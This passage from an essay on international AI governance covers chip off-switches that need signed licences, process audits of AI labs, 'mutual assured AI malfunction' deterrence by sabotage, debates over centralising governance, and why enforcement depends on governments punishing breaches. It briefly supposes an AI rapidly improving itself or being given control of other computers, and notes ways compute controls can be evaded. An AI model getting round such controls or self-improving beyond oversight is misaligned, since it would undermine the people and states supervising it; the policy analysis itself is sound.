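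Fithian thinks the suppliers could greatly slow a superpower that refused to pause, but that imposing a pause on it would be much harder than agreeing on one. The United States would still have all its training chips if it left in the first year, but if it left in the eighth, after retiring most of them, it would have to build a new fleet in full view. If countries did retire their old chips, a hardwired pause would also reverse the growth in computing power that makes a pause more fragile in Gan's model.

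Enforcement could also be automatic. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that generates a random number and works only if it receives a licence for that number with a valid digital signature. The number changes each time, so an old licence cannot be reused. Buterin's soft pause uses the same principle. A government would not have to seize an offender's chips, because they would stop working once they stopped receiving licences. But the design has the same weaknesses as the soft pause. Whoever issued the licences could misuse them, and a state could make chips without the off-switch.

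Other designs limit what developers do as well as what they own. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that the process of developing and deploying frontier AI can be "constrained in ways that can be verified, reported, and independently audited". Rules about process could cover matters that a count of chips can't, such as whether a company tested a model before giving it control of other computers, but they require an auditor to see inside the company. METR's desks at Anthropic show that a company will sometimes agree to this. A military laboratory would be much less likely to agree, because of what else the auditor might learn. Audits are also easier to enforce within one country, where a regulator can act on the findings.

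### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a kind of restraint that needs no treaty. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM) and think it already describes the position of the great powers.

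Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a design that no state has to join. Spies look for dangerous projects, and any rival that feels threatened can respond. It might first have hackers or insiders spoil a training run, then attack the power supply or the cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. The three want governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

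Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which everyone would notice. Under MAIM, a state has to attack first, based on a guess about what is happening inside a building. A state that watched ten harmless projects a year, with a 5 percent chance of misjudging each one, would have about a 40 percent chance of attacking at least one of them by mistake that year.

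David Abecassis, who also worked on MIRI's draft, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the point at which rivals should act was too unclear and might come too late. If the warning sign is an AI that has begun to improve itself quickly, rivals may have only weeks to act. Defenders of MAIM can reply that deterrence doesn't have to be precise, since a government that isn't sure where its rival's limit lies may stay well short of it. That uncertainty is more likely to deter a cautious government than one that expects to win everything by going ahead.

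Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with the hope for a defended world. If Buterin's programme succeeded, a state could build superintelligence behind its defences without fearing sabotage. Gan cites a similar warning by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum that technological advances can make deterrence temporary. MAIM has no treaty for the strongest party to leave, but that party escapes the threat of sabotage as soon as it can protect or hide its data centres.

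### The dispute over centralising AI governance

Most of these designs need somebody to keep records, send inspectors and settle disputes. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of other international bodies to examine whether one organisation should do this work, and found arguments for and against.

A single body carries more political weight than several small ones and avoids duplicating their work. Poorer countries also find it easier to take part, since they can't send diplomats to a dozen forums. But a large organisation is slow to set up and slow to change, and if it breaks down there may be nothing to replace it. Barrett found that strict rules in climate treaties keep countries out while weak ones achieve little, and a single body faces the same choice. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a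 well-designed body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than having many. They expected governance to stay fragmented for now and wanted researchers to watch whether the separate institutions began to organise themselves.

Governance is still fragmented six years later. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a UN dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 alongside separate talks among advanced economies about child safety, supply chains and incident reports.

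The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want far more centralisation. In an essay that LawAI has republished, they propose that the United States and China jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. Each government would see the other's work directly, which would solve much of the verification problem and remove the main reason to race. But the two governments would also share control of the most powerful technology in the world, and no independent competitor would exist to expose a mistake in their laboratory. By contrast, Huw Roberts and colleagues argued in *Global AI governance* (2024) for strengthening existing institutions and the links between them.

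According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the EU to start without either superpower, by admitting AI products to their markets only after safety tests and independent audits. More than thirty political leaders have endorsed greater coordination and an international AI agency. Companies would not want to lose so many customers, so the market rule could work even if Washington stayed out. It would have less effect on models that a company uses only in its own research or sells to its country's army, and those uses pose some of the greatest dangers.

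The verification studies suggest that whether enforcement needs a single centre may depend on the task. A register of chips works best if there is only one, because an owner could show the same chips to two separate registers and hide others. Punishment needs no single centre, and dividing it among several states would make it harder for one government to misuse. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, since it gathers computers into monitored sites and tracks researchers. They think the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence.

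### Acting on a breach

Koopmanschap and Barten say that their analysis stops once somebody has detected a violation. The response then depends on governments. In 2016 a tribunal in The Hague ruled for the Philippines and against China's claims in the South China Sea, but nobody made China obey. Browne (2026) recalls in *China’s maritime playbook for AI* that China's foreign ministry called the ruling "nothing but a scrap of paper". Ten years later, China's coastguard was still firing water cannon at Philippine boats.

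Better detection adds little if governments seldom respond to the breaches it reveals. If inspectors catch 90 percent of breaches and governments punish 30 percent of those they hear about, a violator faces a 27 percent chance of punishment. Raising detection to 99 percent increases that chance only to about 30 percent, while doubling the punishment rate to 60 percent increases it to 54 percent.

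The penalties that governments would be most willing to impose may also be the least useful. In Gan's model, a country threatens to restart its own AI development if it catches its rival cheating, and the threat is believable because restarting would serve its interests. But if the threat fails to deter the rival, carrying it out brings back the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. Sanctions or sabotage might preserve the pause, but governments would have to accept lost trade or a risk of war. Although engineers can test whether a camera, a power meter or a chip would reveal a secret training run, they can't test whether a president who saw the evidence would accept those consequences.
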